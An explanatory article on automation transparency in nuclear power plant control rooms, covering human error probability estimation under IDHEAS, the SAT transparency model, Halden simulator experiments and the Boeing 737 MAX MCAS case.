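# Automation transparency and human error estimates in nuclear control rooms

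## Control-room automation and the estimation of human error

Automation transparency is the design principle that operators supervising an automated system should be able to observe its responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings and effects. In a nuclear power plant, the operators are the main control room crew, and the automation ranges from simple valve controllers to software that diagnoses faults and recommends responses. Designers favor transparency because they expect operators to make fewer mistakes when they can see what the automation is doing. Safety analysts estimate the probability that the crew will fail at each human action on which the plant's safety depends, and they need to know whether a more transparent system justifies a lower estimate.

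### The crew and the automation it supervises

A control-room crew consists of operators, who watch the indicators and work the controls, and a supervisor, who directs them. Other operators inspect equipment and turn valves by hand out in the plant. While the reactor runs at steady power, the control-room crew has little to adjust. According to *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, people are still needed to start the plant up, shut it down for refueling, manage the concentration of boron in the coolant and, above all, diagnose and respond to faults.

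Automatic controllers do most of the routine work. An operator enters a target value, such as the water level in a tank. The controller compares the target with a sensor reading and signals a valve to open or close until the reading matches the target. Most US reactors use simple controllers like this, each regulating one variable independently. A separate protection system trips the reactor (shuts it down at once) when a critical measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers set those limits conservatively because some events develop too fast for people to diagnose.

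The remaining faults are slower and milder, and a crew that finds the cause in time can often keep the plant running. Thomas, Boring and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, an earlier report on the same Idaho software, that the industry has mostly tried to make such faults rarer by investing in reliable equipment, but they still happen.

When something goes wrong, operators match the alarms and readings to the entry conditions of a written procedure and follow its steps to a diagnosis and the necessary actions, rather than reasoning from first principles. The pages have two columns, one for the action and one for what to do if the expected response does not occur. In an emergency, the crew first confirms that the reactor has shut down and that power and cooling are available, then works through the diagnostic steps. All of these steps are meant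 to protect the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and the containment building. A crew can follow this method without fully understanding the event, but it must read the state of the plant correctly to be in the right procedure.

### A leak that level control hides

In a pressurized-water reactor at full power, a side loop continuously draws off some of the coolant, cleans it in demineralizers and collects it in a volume control tank, from which pumps return it to the reactor. Suppose a joint at one of the demineralizers begins to leak. Less water reaches the tank and the level starts to drop, so the automatic level control adds make-up water and the level recovers. The tank level, which an operator would naturally check, now looks normal. The sign of trouble is that the make-up supply is running more than it should. When the leak grows too large for the make-up supply to match, the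 level falls again and the crew has little time to respond.

Automatic controls can hide a fault even when they are working correctly. In a passage of *Ironies of Automation* quoted in the blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020), the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) warned that they can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for the change it causes, so that no trend shows until the situation is beyond control. Her remedy was to have the automation monitor for unusual movements as well as correct them. Similar masking can occur in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the coolant under pressure. If one of its safety valves leaks, the level controller automatically raises the flow of replacement water, according to *Pressurizer Level & Press Control*, a set of exam notes for operators. *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* likewise gives a small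 cooling-system leak as an example of a disturbance that may not be apparent until it reaches a critical threshold.

Thomas and colleagues based a demonstration on the later stage of the demineralizer leak, when 223 gallons (about 840 liters) a minute are escaping and the make-up supply can't keep up. Under the existing procedure, operators must check whether the leak exceeds the make-up capacity and, if it does, trip the reactor by hand, because a low tank level could damage the pumps. Finding and closing off the leak would avoid the shutdown, but Thomas and colleagues report a judgment that operators would struggle to do so in time.

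Their prototype detects that the level is falling before it reaches its warning limit, and reports an unidentified loss of coolant. A countdown clock can show the predicted time left before a trip becomes necessary. After sensor checks and diagnosis, the screen shows a 99.9 percent probability of a leak in the demineralizer loop, highlights that stretch of pipe on a diagram, and recommends the procedure for coolant leakage. The operator can disregard the recommendation or open the procedure on the same screen, with plant readings and working controls built into the steps. Two valve movements send the coolant around the leaking section. The operator can make them one at a time or press a run button to have the software carry out the sequence, which a stop button can interrupt.

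The 99.9 percent figure was scripted. In the 2013 version, the software already had the identity of the fault the experimenters had triggered, so the demonstration shows what a crew would see but not how often a real diagnosis would be right.

The tank's level controller is an example of component-level automation, which controls a single piece of equipment. The run button comes closer to agent-oriented automation, which takes over a sequence of tasks as a crew member would. An operator may need quite different information about each.

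### From a missed leak to a number

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) models how a plant could come to harm. According to *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, a 2021 methods report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a PRA addresses what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts start from an initiating event, such as a leak, and trace the branches that follow as each safety system works or fails. Where a branch depends on people, they add a human failure event, which is the failure of a particular required action. In the leak example, the event might be that the crew fails to isolate the leak or trip the reactor before the tank level endangers the pumps. The probability of that event is the human error probability (HEP), which analysts use in the calculation just as they use the failure probability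 of a valve.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leak occurs once in a hundred years of reactor operation, the HEP is 0.01, and the backup equipment needed afterward fails once in a thousand demands. The frequency of the whole sequence is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 per year, or once in ten million years. Lowering the HEP to 0.005 halves that frequency. Analysts give "credit" for a feature of the design, training or procedures when they lower a HEP because of it. The NRC's staff use PRA to review certain requests to amend a plant's license and to judge the seriousness of inspection findings, so unjustified credit for a design can make a plant look safer than it is.

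Human error probabilities (HEPs) come from human reliability analysis, which has about 50 methods, and the estimates are uncertain. When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners compared several of these methods with simulator experiments, they found that the HEP for a given scenario varied with the method, the analyst and the crew. The NRC responded by developing the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS).

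The NRC's 2022 manual, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describes the version for calculating human error probabilities. Analysts first write an account of the scenario. They then divide the required action into tasks and identify the critical ones, meaning those where a single failure would make the whole action fail. For each critical task, they consider which of five functions could fail.

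| Function | What it covers | A possible failure in the leak case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues or gathering information | Nobody notices that the make-up supply is running more than usual |
| Understanding | Combining the information into a picture of the situation | The crew blames a faulty level sensor |
| Decisionmaking | Choosing a strategy, planning, weighing options | The crew keeps searching for the leak when it should trip the reactor |
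| Action execution | Carrying out the decision on the equipment | An operator moves the wrong valve |
| Coordination between teams | Several teams working together on an action | The control room and a field operator misunderstand each other about which section to isolate |

The control-room crew counts as one team, so a supervisor's failure to catch an operator's slip belongs under one of the first four functions. Operators out in the plant generally count as a separate team because they may have their own task objectives.

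Time enters separately. The overall probability is

HEP = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

where P<sub>c</sub> is the probability that one of the functions fails even though the crew has enough time, and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the action takes longer than the plant allows. If P<sub>c</sub> is 0.01 and P<sub>t</sub> is 0.02, the HEP is 0.0298. A masked leak can raise both terms. The early cues are weak, which makes detection less likely, and by the time a clear cue appears the crew may have less time left to act.

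### Why transparency might change the number

A performance-influencing factor (PIF) is a condition that changes the probability of human error. IDHEAS has 20 PIFs, including noise, staffing, training and time pressure, in four groups: environment, system, personnel and task. They are based on the idea that attention, memory and other mental processes work well only within certain limits, and that bad conditions push people toward those limits. Analysts look for a factor's attributes, which are the specific ways it makes error more likely, such as an indicator that does not stand out, rather than scoring the factor as a whole.

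One of the 20 factors is how transparent systems, and their instrumentation and control, are to personnel. The NRC's rationale is that people who cannot tell how a system operates, or how it depends on other systems, can make errors in unusual scenarios because they do not understand what they are dealing with. In the case of the leak, for example, an operator who can see that the level control is compensating, and by how much, has a cue that the tank level does not provide. Thomas and colleagues similarly write that the reasoning of support software must be transparent and familiar to the operator.

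More disclosure may also not always help. Each new indicator competes for attention with everything else on the control boards, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis could leave a crew further from the truth than no explanation at all. In some other fields, such as computer networking, "transparent" has the opposite meaning and describes technology so unobtrusive that the user does not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with the "seeing-into" kind that human-factors specialists usually mean. They treat both as possible design strategies, since fail-safe automation that runs invisibly in the background might free up operators' capacity. For support systems like the Idaho prototype, they consider it a key question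 how much operators need to understand the underlying logic.

IDHEAS has separate factors for poor transparency, poor displays and missing information, and analysts could record the hidden leak under any of them. Recording it under several would inflate the HEP, and the NRC's manual warns against such double counting.

### The Halden laboratory and its simulators

Much of the evidence on transparency in nuclear control rooms comes from Halden, Norway, where the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs the Halden Project. The project started in 1958 to make nuclear plants safer, at first through research on fuels and materials in a local reactor, according to IFE's *Halden Human Technology Organisation HTO*. Research on operators developed alongside the reactor work. The reactor closed in 2018, according to IFE's *UK joins the Halden HTO Project*, but the human-factors program continued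 in simulator laboratories. Organizations from 12 countries now take part, including regulators, plant owners and reactor vendors.

The main facility is HAMMLAB, the Halden Human-Machine Laboratory, which has three full-scope simulators that each reproduce the behavior of a whole plant. IFE's *HAMMLAB* describes them as a modern pressurized-water reactor, a Swedish boiling-water reactor and an imagined station of 12 small reactors. Professional crews operate the simulated plant while researchers in a gallery run the scenario and record speech, video, plant data, every operator action and sometimes eye movements. Subject-matter experts rate the crew's performance. Work on automation continues there. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025), the draft program for an October 2026 meeting, lists talks on making sense of automation and on cooperating with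 adaptive procedures, as well as a Korean proposal to curb operators' overreliance on AI support.

Full-scope simulator studies deserve more weight than desktop experiments with students, because a human error probability (HEP) describes a trained crew in a working plant. A student watching a simplified tank on a laptop has no colleague to catch a slip, no procedure to fall back on, and no years of experience with the real system. A display that helps a novice may add nothing for someone who already knows what the level control does. In a full-scope simulator, the crew must also divide its attention between the leak and the rest of the plant, and handle the consequences of any wrong action. Desktop studies are still useful for isolating a single cause, and they can include far more people.

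The main weakness of the simulator studies is how few crews took part. One licensed crew participated in studies at HAMMLAB in 2022 and seven did in 2023, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project*. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* reports a test of the Idaho system with two licensed crews. If seven crews each faced the leak once and none of them failed, the true probability of failure could still be as high as 35 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a probability above 1 percent, researchers would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure. Simulator studies can therefore compare how crews perform with and without a transparent display, but they are far too small to directly measure the low probabilities often used in risk assessments.

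## What transparent automation shows the operator

A designer has to decide what a transparent display will show before researchers can compare crews with and without it. The definition of transparency lists six things that an operator should be able to observe, and each calls for different information. The table applies these six to the demineralizer leak early on, while the level control is still topping up the volume control tank fast enough to hide the loss. The figures are illustrative.

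| Item | What a display could show during the leak |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | The level control is in automatic mode and regulates make-up water to the tank. Finding leaks is the crew's job. |
| Capability | The make-up supply can deliver at most 150 gallons a minute. |
| Goal | The target tank level is 50 percent. |
| Current activity | The make-up valve is partly open and 90 gallons a minute are flowing in. |
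| Inner logic | The valve opens further as the measured level falls below the target. The measurement comes from a single sensor. |
| Effect | Make-up has added 5,400 gallons in the past hour, compared with a usual 200. Without it, the level would be falling. |

An ordinary control board may already show the target, the level and the valve position. The entry for effect points to the leak, but even with all six entries in view, the operator has to work out that water is escaping. Responsibilities and capabilities seldom change during a shift, so training and manuals can cover much of them, but activities and effects change by the minute and should be shown on the screen.

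Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen (2013), in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, say the operator should gain "automation awareness", which means perceiving the automation's current status, understanding what that status means for the plant, and estimating what will come next. They designed their simulator's displays to make the automation easy to observe and its failures easy to manage, while keeping workload low.

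### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

Engineers who build remote-controlled robots call a system "transparent" when the operator sees through it and feels in direct contact with the distant object. They aim for this with short delays, good feedback and immersive displays. An engineer in this field who was asked for "transparent level control" could reasonably deliver a controller with no indicators at all, while a human-factors specialist would deliver something like the table above.

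To prevent such mix-ups, Skraaning, Jamieson and two colleagues proposed in a 2019 Halden report calling the seeing-into sense "apparency", a word they took from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of undersea robots. Skraaning and colleagues warn that designers trained in one discipline may not know how another uses "transparency", and that misunderstanding what a design was meant to achieve makes it harder to verify that the design achieves it.

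The word "apparent" has not replaced "transparent". Skraaning and colleagues themselves mostly used "seeing-into transparency" in 2020. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call "apparent" the better description but still use "transparent". Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out the same ambiguity in debates about AI in *Varieties of Transparency*.

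### Hiding automation on purpose

Boeing hid a piece of automation in the 737 MAX, and Skraaning and colleagues treat the two crashes that followed as a warning for the nuclear industry. The company wanted a more fuel-efficient 737 that handled like earlier models, because retraining pilots is expensive. The new engines did not fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher. That made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply during takeoff and risk a stall.

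Boeing corrected for this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high during manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots got no indication of this. Boeing had considered a warning light for an MCAS failure but later merged it with the failure indicator for another system. In emails shown at a US Senate hearing, MCAS's developers asked to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual and the training material, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, agreed. According to meeting minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

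On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor falsely indicated a steep angle. MCAS responded as its designers intended and forced the nose down, while the pilots struggled against a system they could not see. The crashes killed 346 people, 189 on the first flight and 157 on the second. (Skraaning and colleagues print 364, apparently by swapping two digits.)

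By some accounts, Boeing told pilots what MCAS did only after the first crash. Pilots can learn from a bulletin what the automation is responsible for, but in a diving aircraft they also need to know what it is doing at that moment. Skraaning and colleagues believe that seeing into the system would have helped the crews greatly. The crashes had several causes, however, and the researchers also speculate that hidden automation might have been safe if MCAS had compared several sensors, maintenance had been better and the cockpit had not overloaded the pilots.

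Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars as a counterexample. It corrects for lost traction during braking and steering without involving the driver, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to explain to drivers how it works. They also think a display that disclosed everything about advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators.

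They leave open when automation should show its actions and when it should hide them. One plausible test is whether a person will ever have to step in. A driver in a skid has neither the time nor the need to control each brake, but the 737 pilots had to trim the stabilizer themselves. The tank's level control is closer to MCAS, because once the leak exceeds the make-up supply, the crew must isolate the leak or trip the reactor.

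### How deeply operators need to understand

A designer who decides to show the automation must also decide how much of it an operator should understand. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three depths:

- **Full comprehension.** Operators have a deep functional understanding of the automation's inner workings, as if it sat in a glass box. In the leak case, they could predict how the make-up valve would respond to any reading.
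- **Attainable comprehension.** Operators can form a simplified rationale for the decisions of software that is otherwise opaque. Skraaning and colleagues call this a translucent box. An operator might learn which readings pointed to a leak without being able to follow the whole calculation.
- **Minimal comprehension.** The automation is invisible to operators, as in a black box. They see a steady tank level and nothing of what keeps it steady.

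The idea of attainable comprehension came from explainable AI, a branch of computer science that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable. Developers can build a model that is interpretable by design, so that a person can follow the steps it actually uses, or they can build an opaque model, such as a deep neural network, and explain its outputs afterward (post hoc). A post hoc explanation might be a simpler model that imitates the original, a ranking of the inputs that mattered most, or a visualization.

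For example, an interpretable leak detector might subtract the flow leaving the demineralizers from the flow entering them and report a leak when the difference exceeds a fixed limit. An operator can read both flow meters, do the subtraction and see why the alarm came on. A neural network trained on simulated faults might instead report a 99.9 percent probability of a leak in the same place, while a second program lists the readings that most influenced the result. The operator can check those readings, but not how the network got from them to its diagnosis. The list is also an approximation, so it may misrepresent what the network did.

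Researchers first developed both approaches for the people who build AI systems. A programmer looking for a flaw in a model knows how it works and has hours to study an explanation, whereas an operator may have only minutes while also running the plant. More recent work focuses on end users. DARPA, the US defense research agency, designed its explainable-AI program to help them understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems.

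Skraaning and colleagues saw a dilemma for the nuclear industry, because the most capable systems had so far been the hardest to understand. Nuclear power could fall behind its competitors if it rejected them, but adopting them might mean relying on software that neither its designers nor the operators fully understand. They suggested that opaque software might first enter control rooms as operator support. They found no established method for designing translucent automation, and could only suggest looking at how people work with partners they do not fully understand, such as a rider with a horse. They also asked how a regulator could verify that such a design was adequate.

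### The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model

The most prominent framework for deciding what to disclose comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it for people who supervise "agents", meaning robots and software that act with some independence. They started from the work of Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts information about the agent into three corresponding levels:

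- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. For the level control, this would include the target level and the present make-up flow.
- **Level 2** adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent takes into account. The flow is high because the level keeps dropping below the target, and the supply has a maximum.
- **Level 3** gives the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty. If the leak keeps growing at its present rate, the make-up supply will fall short in about 40 minutes, give or take 10.

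In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. A crew facing a large leak might need to know only which two valves to move and whether moving them will stabilize the tank level in time.

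Chen and colleagues want operators' trust to match the automation's reliability, so that operators accept correct recommendations and override wrong ones. Greater transparency should therefore lower trust when it reveals that a system is unreliable. They expect workload to rise because operators have more to read, although a display can offset some of this by calculating projections for them.

The 2014 model dealt only with what an agent discloses about itself. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended it to cover who is responsible for which task. It also made communication two-way, so a person who knows that one of the agent's constraints no longer matters can tell the agent to ignore it.

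### Experiments on the SAT model

The strongest support for the model comes from an experiment in which students defended a simulated military base with uncrewed vehicles. A software agent suggested plans, some of them wrong, and the students decided which to use. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the students accepted correct plans and rejected wrong ones most reliably when the display included all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a later version of the experiment, in which participants again made better decisions with more disclosure but responded more slowly. In a control room, better decisions could lower the chance that the crew fails despite having enough time, but slower ones could raise the chance that it runs out of time.

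A second set of experiments involved RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. When participants knew little about the alternative route, adding a brief reason, such as dense fog ahead, made them less likely to accept bad recommendations. When the display also showed how old that information was, participants did about as badly as those who got no reason. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous. In a follow-up in which participants had information about both routes, the reasons did not clearly help and seemed to hurt people prone to complacency.

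In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the evidence for SAT and concluded that it would be premature to treat the model as validated. They found:

- **Task performance** sometimes improved as the model predicts, but did not always follow the expected trend from level to level.
- **Workload** effects were mostly weak and statistically insignificant. One experiment found a large effect, but only on some dimensions of workload.
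- **Trust** results were occasionally compelling, but in one study they held only for particular blocks of the data.
- **Situation awareness** went unreported in several studies, even though the model takes its name from it. One study found some of the predicted improvements and another found none.

Skraaning and colleagues describe the improvements in situation awareness as small but report effect sizes (eta squared) of 0.6 to 0.7, which would mean the display accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in scores. The decimal point seems to be misplaced, since Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report 0.061 and 0.066 for what appear to be the same results. Those values, about 6 percent of the variation, count as medium by the usual benchmarks.

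A more basic problem is that different displays put different information under the same level. In one SAT experiment, where participants monitored a robotic mule carrying a squad's supplies, the Level 1 display already included the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, although reasoning belongs to Level 2. If "Level 2" means something different in each experiment, the results cannot show whether Level 2 information helps. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition with no transparency information, which would give a clearer test of the model's predictions. A 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft noted similar inconsistencies between displays.

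In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, the model's developers are more positive, describing the gains in task performance across their studies as consistent. That description fits the base-defense experiments better than the RoboLeader ones.

### Reviews beyond the SAT model

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed seeing-into transparency more broadly, screening 1,575 papers and keeping 17 experimental studies, eight of which used SAT. The results generally favored transparency. The clearest gains came when people judged an agent's proposals, as a crew would with the recommendations of the Idaho support software. Three such studies found that transparency improved decisions about which proposals to accept, and no study found that it made them less accurate. Only two of the 17 studies found that workload rose. When people only monitored an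 agent, the benefits were unclear, partly because few studies measured performance.

A statistical analysis was less encouraging. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, identified 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Many were too different to compare, because some added one type of information to a display and others added several. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi reports that a pooled analysis of ten comparable studies could not establish an average improvement in performance. Rajabiyazdi concluded overall that there is "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

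These findings can be reconciled because van de Merwe and colleagues described the direction of results across varied studies, whereas Rajabiyazdi estimated the average size of the effect in a narrower set. That set had only ten studies, so the analysis may have missed a real improvement. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that unfavorable results went unpublished. The analysis was based on the assumption that the true effect differs from one study to another, so even a positive average would not guarantee a benefit in a particular control room.

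Newer studies still find that transparency helps with specific tasks. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested whether people managing uncrewed vehicles do better when they choose how much the display shows about the automation. Greater transparency made their use of the automation more accurate, but Tatasciore and colleagues found no further gain from letting them choose the level.

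Little of this research involved anyone like a reactor operator. Of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, 12 used participants who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents, and more than half had a military setting. Only one, a set of three experiments with licensed operators at Halden, concerned nuclear power.

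## The Halden experiments on transparent automation

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope nuclear simulator. In Experiments 1 and 2, displays showed what component-level automation was doing, and the results appeared to confirm that such displays improve crew performance. Experiment 3 tested agent-oriented automation, which carried out procedure steps itself and had its own dedicated displays, and the benefit did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that transparency seems to work as expected at the component level, but that designers should be cautious about assuming the same for agent-oriented automation.

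The distinction matters in practice because US researchers are already turning paper procedures into software. The software keeps the operator's place, checks that they have selected the right component, does calculations and enables only the steps that apply. Skraaning and colleagues expected such functions to reduce errors, but thought it was unclear what operators need to know about how the functions work.

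### Automatic devices that act out of sight

The automation in Experiments 1 and 2 consisted of five kinds of device. The middle column of the table follows the definitions in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a talk on earlier Halden research. The right-hand column illustrates how each device could mislead an operator who cannot see it working.

| Device | What it does | How it could mislead |
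|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Prevents an action in a safety-critical situation | A pump will not start, and the operator suspects a broken motor |
| Controller | Regulates a quantity such as power, temperature or pressure | A steady tank level hides a leak |
| Limitation | Keeps a value within its set operating range | Power stops rising although the operator has asked for more |
| Protection | Keeps a value from passing a safety-critical limit | A valve closes and nobody in the crew has touched it |
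| Program | Switches a group of components on or off in a set order | The operator starts a pump by hand just before the program would have done so |

In most of these cases, the operator sees an effect on the plant without seeing its cause. A pump that will not start may have a broken motor, no power supply or an active interlock. If the display does not show the interlock, the operator has to rule out the causes one by one, perhaps by sending a colleague to inspect the pump. A symbol beside the pump on the display could show whether an interlock is active.

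This plausibly explains why performance improved. A trained operator already knows what an interlock is and roughly when it should act, so the display only has to show that one is active. Skraaning and Jamieson likewise suggest that transparency can compensate for the harm hidden automation does at the component level. However, their displays covered all five kinds of device, so a designer cannot tell from the overall improvement which disclosures were worth the screen space.

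### The data behind Experiments 1 and 2

Halden researchers had studied the same question about two decades earlier, in a program on "human-centered automation". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Virtual projects at Halden*, automation counted as human-centered only if it left operators with tasks that a person could be expected to handle, and if operators had enough information, controls and time to act efficiently.

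*Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Skjerve, Strand and Saarni, 2002) describes two closely related experiments from the program. Licensed operators in a full-scale simulator dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface reported the automatic system's activity explicitly, through graphics and verbal feedback. The other gave only implicit information, so operators had to work out what the automation was doing from other signs, such as the plant's behavior.

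In the earlier experiment, the explicit interface had no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but the results pointed to specific changes the interface needed. In the later experiment, there was a clear effect.

In 2004, Skjerve and Skraaning published a journal article on cooperation between operators and automation in nuclear plants. It probably draws on the same two experiments, because Jamieson and Skraaning's timeline of Halden automation research lists only two studies under the name "human-centered automation", one in 2000 and one in 2001.

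Experiments 1 and 2 in the 2019 article probably reuse these data as well, since they also involved licensed operators, a full-scope simulator and displays that showed what automatic devices were doing. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, places Halden's full-scope experiments on transparency between 1997 and 2010. The researchers then reanalyzed those experiments, reviewed the literature and built prototypes, so an article published in 2019 most likely contains older data.

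If the data do overlap, the published conclusion about one of the experiments changed. Skjerve, Strand and Saarni found no clear effect in their earlier experiment, whereas Skraaning and Jamieson count both of their component-level experiments as support for transparency. A reanalysis with other measures or statistical methods could explain the difference, and the reanalysis might well be better than the original. But a benefit that appears in only one analysis of an experiment is weaker evidence than one that appears in both.

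The papers from 2002, 2004 and 2019 may all describe the same two experiments, so an analyst could easily mistake them for three independent confirmations.

### A plant that starts itself up

Experiment 3 is almost certainly part of a large experiment that Halden ran in 2009. Jamieson and Skraaning list transparency among the conditions that varied in that experiment, and its automation took over the work of starting up the plant. The other Halden studies they describe in which software carried out procedures are from 2001 and 2002, and compared degrees of automation rather than transparency.

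Johnsen (2010), in *Fremtidige driftsformer og kontrollsystemer* ("Future modes of operation and control systems"), reproduces a summary of the 2009 experiment by Eitrheim, Skraaning and colleagues. Nine crews of three operators each went through eight scenarios on HAMBO, Halden's boiling-water simulator. The scenarios covered different parts of the transition from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power. Each scenario had an easy period of 11 to 13 minutes, then a break, then a difficult period of 22 to 24 minutes.

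The automation performed the control tasks needed to raise the plant's power and did basic monitoring as long as the plant behaved normally. When something failed, the operators had to help. They had never worked with automation that took active control of a whole plant.

Jamieson presented displays for this kind of automation in slides that Johnsen (2011), in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* ("Visualization and interfaces"), reproduces. The slides do not name an experiment, but they describe a software agent with the same goal of 50 percent power, and several of the same researchers worked on it. Operators had two main views:

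- **The automation overview** used circles to show the agent's status and the activities it planned on the way to its goal. A separate area gave the status of each step in the current activity, along with any alarms.
- **The plant status overview** showed the whole start-up from cold to full power, divided into sectors that each stood for part of the procedure.

Operators could set the agent to "Hand", which switched it off, or to "Auto". If the agent ran into a problem, it paused and held the plant in its current state. In one example in the slides, the agent stopped because of a problem with the seal steam, which keeps air from leaking into the turbine. The operator had to fix the problem and press "Continue" before the start-up could resume.

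The 2009 experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. In half the scenarios, a reactor operator, a turbine operator and a shift supervisor ran one highly automated plant, much as they would at work. In the other half, the same three people ran two plants. A main operator was alone in charge of the reactor and turbine of Plant A, while an assistant operator controlled the turbine of Plant B by hand and helped with Plant A when needed. A work manager was responsible for both plants.

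### Whether the displays overloaded the crews

Operators became overloaded in 2009, possibly because of more disclosure. Knowing what the researchers measured would help determine whether that was the cause.

The researchers scored task performance with the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS). Process experts listed in advance what operators should ideally detect and do in each scenario, and an expert then rated the operators against the list. On one item, operators earned two points for having a field operator change a filter and asking maintenance to clean it, one point for only having it changed, and none for doing nothing.

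To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked each operator whether certain readings, such as the total feedwater flow, had recently fallen, stayed the same or risen. The score was the proportion of answers that agreed with an expert's. Operators also rated their own performance and the complexity of the task, and the supervisors and work managers filled in a workload questionnaire.

The summary gives statistics for three results:

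| Result | F statistic | p-value | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scores were lower when the crew ran two plants | F(1, 8) = 15.20 | 0.005 | 0.655 |
| The drop was larger in the difficult period | F(1, 8) = 4.59 | 0.064 | 0.365 |
| The effect of the transparent displays on situation awareness depended on the staffing | F(1, 64) = 3.96 | 0.051 | 0.058 |

Eta squared here is the share of the variation that an effect explains, after setting aside the other effects in the analysis. By that measure, running two plants had a very large effect on task scores, and the interaction between displays and staffing had a modest effect on situation awareness.

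Crews that ran two plants with the transparent displays had better situation awareness than crews with the traditional staffing, which surprised the researchers. A main operator's job was largely to watch the automation, so displays of its activity may have been more useful in that role.

The result is also less certain than its p-value suggests. Counting each of the nine crews once would leave 8 degrees of freedom for estimating random variation, as in the other two rows. The reported 64 implies that the analysis counted several observations from each crew. If observations from the same crew resemble one another and the analysis did not allow for that, the true uncertainty is larger.

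Eitrheim and colleagues attribute the overload to the new roles and the responsibility for two plants, not to the displays. The interviews support this explanation. Three of the main operators felt they could not look after both the reactor and the turbine, and most crews stressed the advantage of having more people in the control room.

Eitrheim and colleagues raise one possibility that involves the displays. Operators may have put keeping an overview of the plant and the automation ahead of diagnosing and correcting faults. That would explain why the crews with two plants had good situation awareness but poor task scores. But the published comparison of task scores does not separate the transparent displays from the others, so it cannot show whether the displays made the trade-off worse.

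Jamieson's slides come closer to a test. Overall task performance was no different with the software agent than without it, but operators became worse at detecting things. The displays also increased their trust in the automation. Operators may have missed signals because reading about the agent overloaded them, or because they trusted the agent to do the monitoring and looked less carefully themselves. A designer would remove information to fix the first problem, but would make the limits of the agent's monitoring more obvious to fix the second. The comparison changed both the automation and the displays, so it can't isolate the effect of disclosure.

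Outside the control room, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. A more transparent collision-avoidance system improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. This is only mildly reassuring for control rooms, because the navigators' task was to interpret the system's output, while a crew that must also run a plant has less attention to spare.

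### Why Experiment 3 found no benefit

Skraaning and Jamieson distinguished component-level from agent-oriented automation, and the difference probably matters. An interlock has one function and two states, whereas an agent that starts up a reactor has a plan, a current step, reasons for pausing and a way of dealing with errors. The operator may need to know any of these at a given moment.

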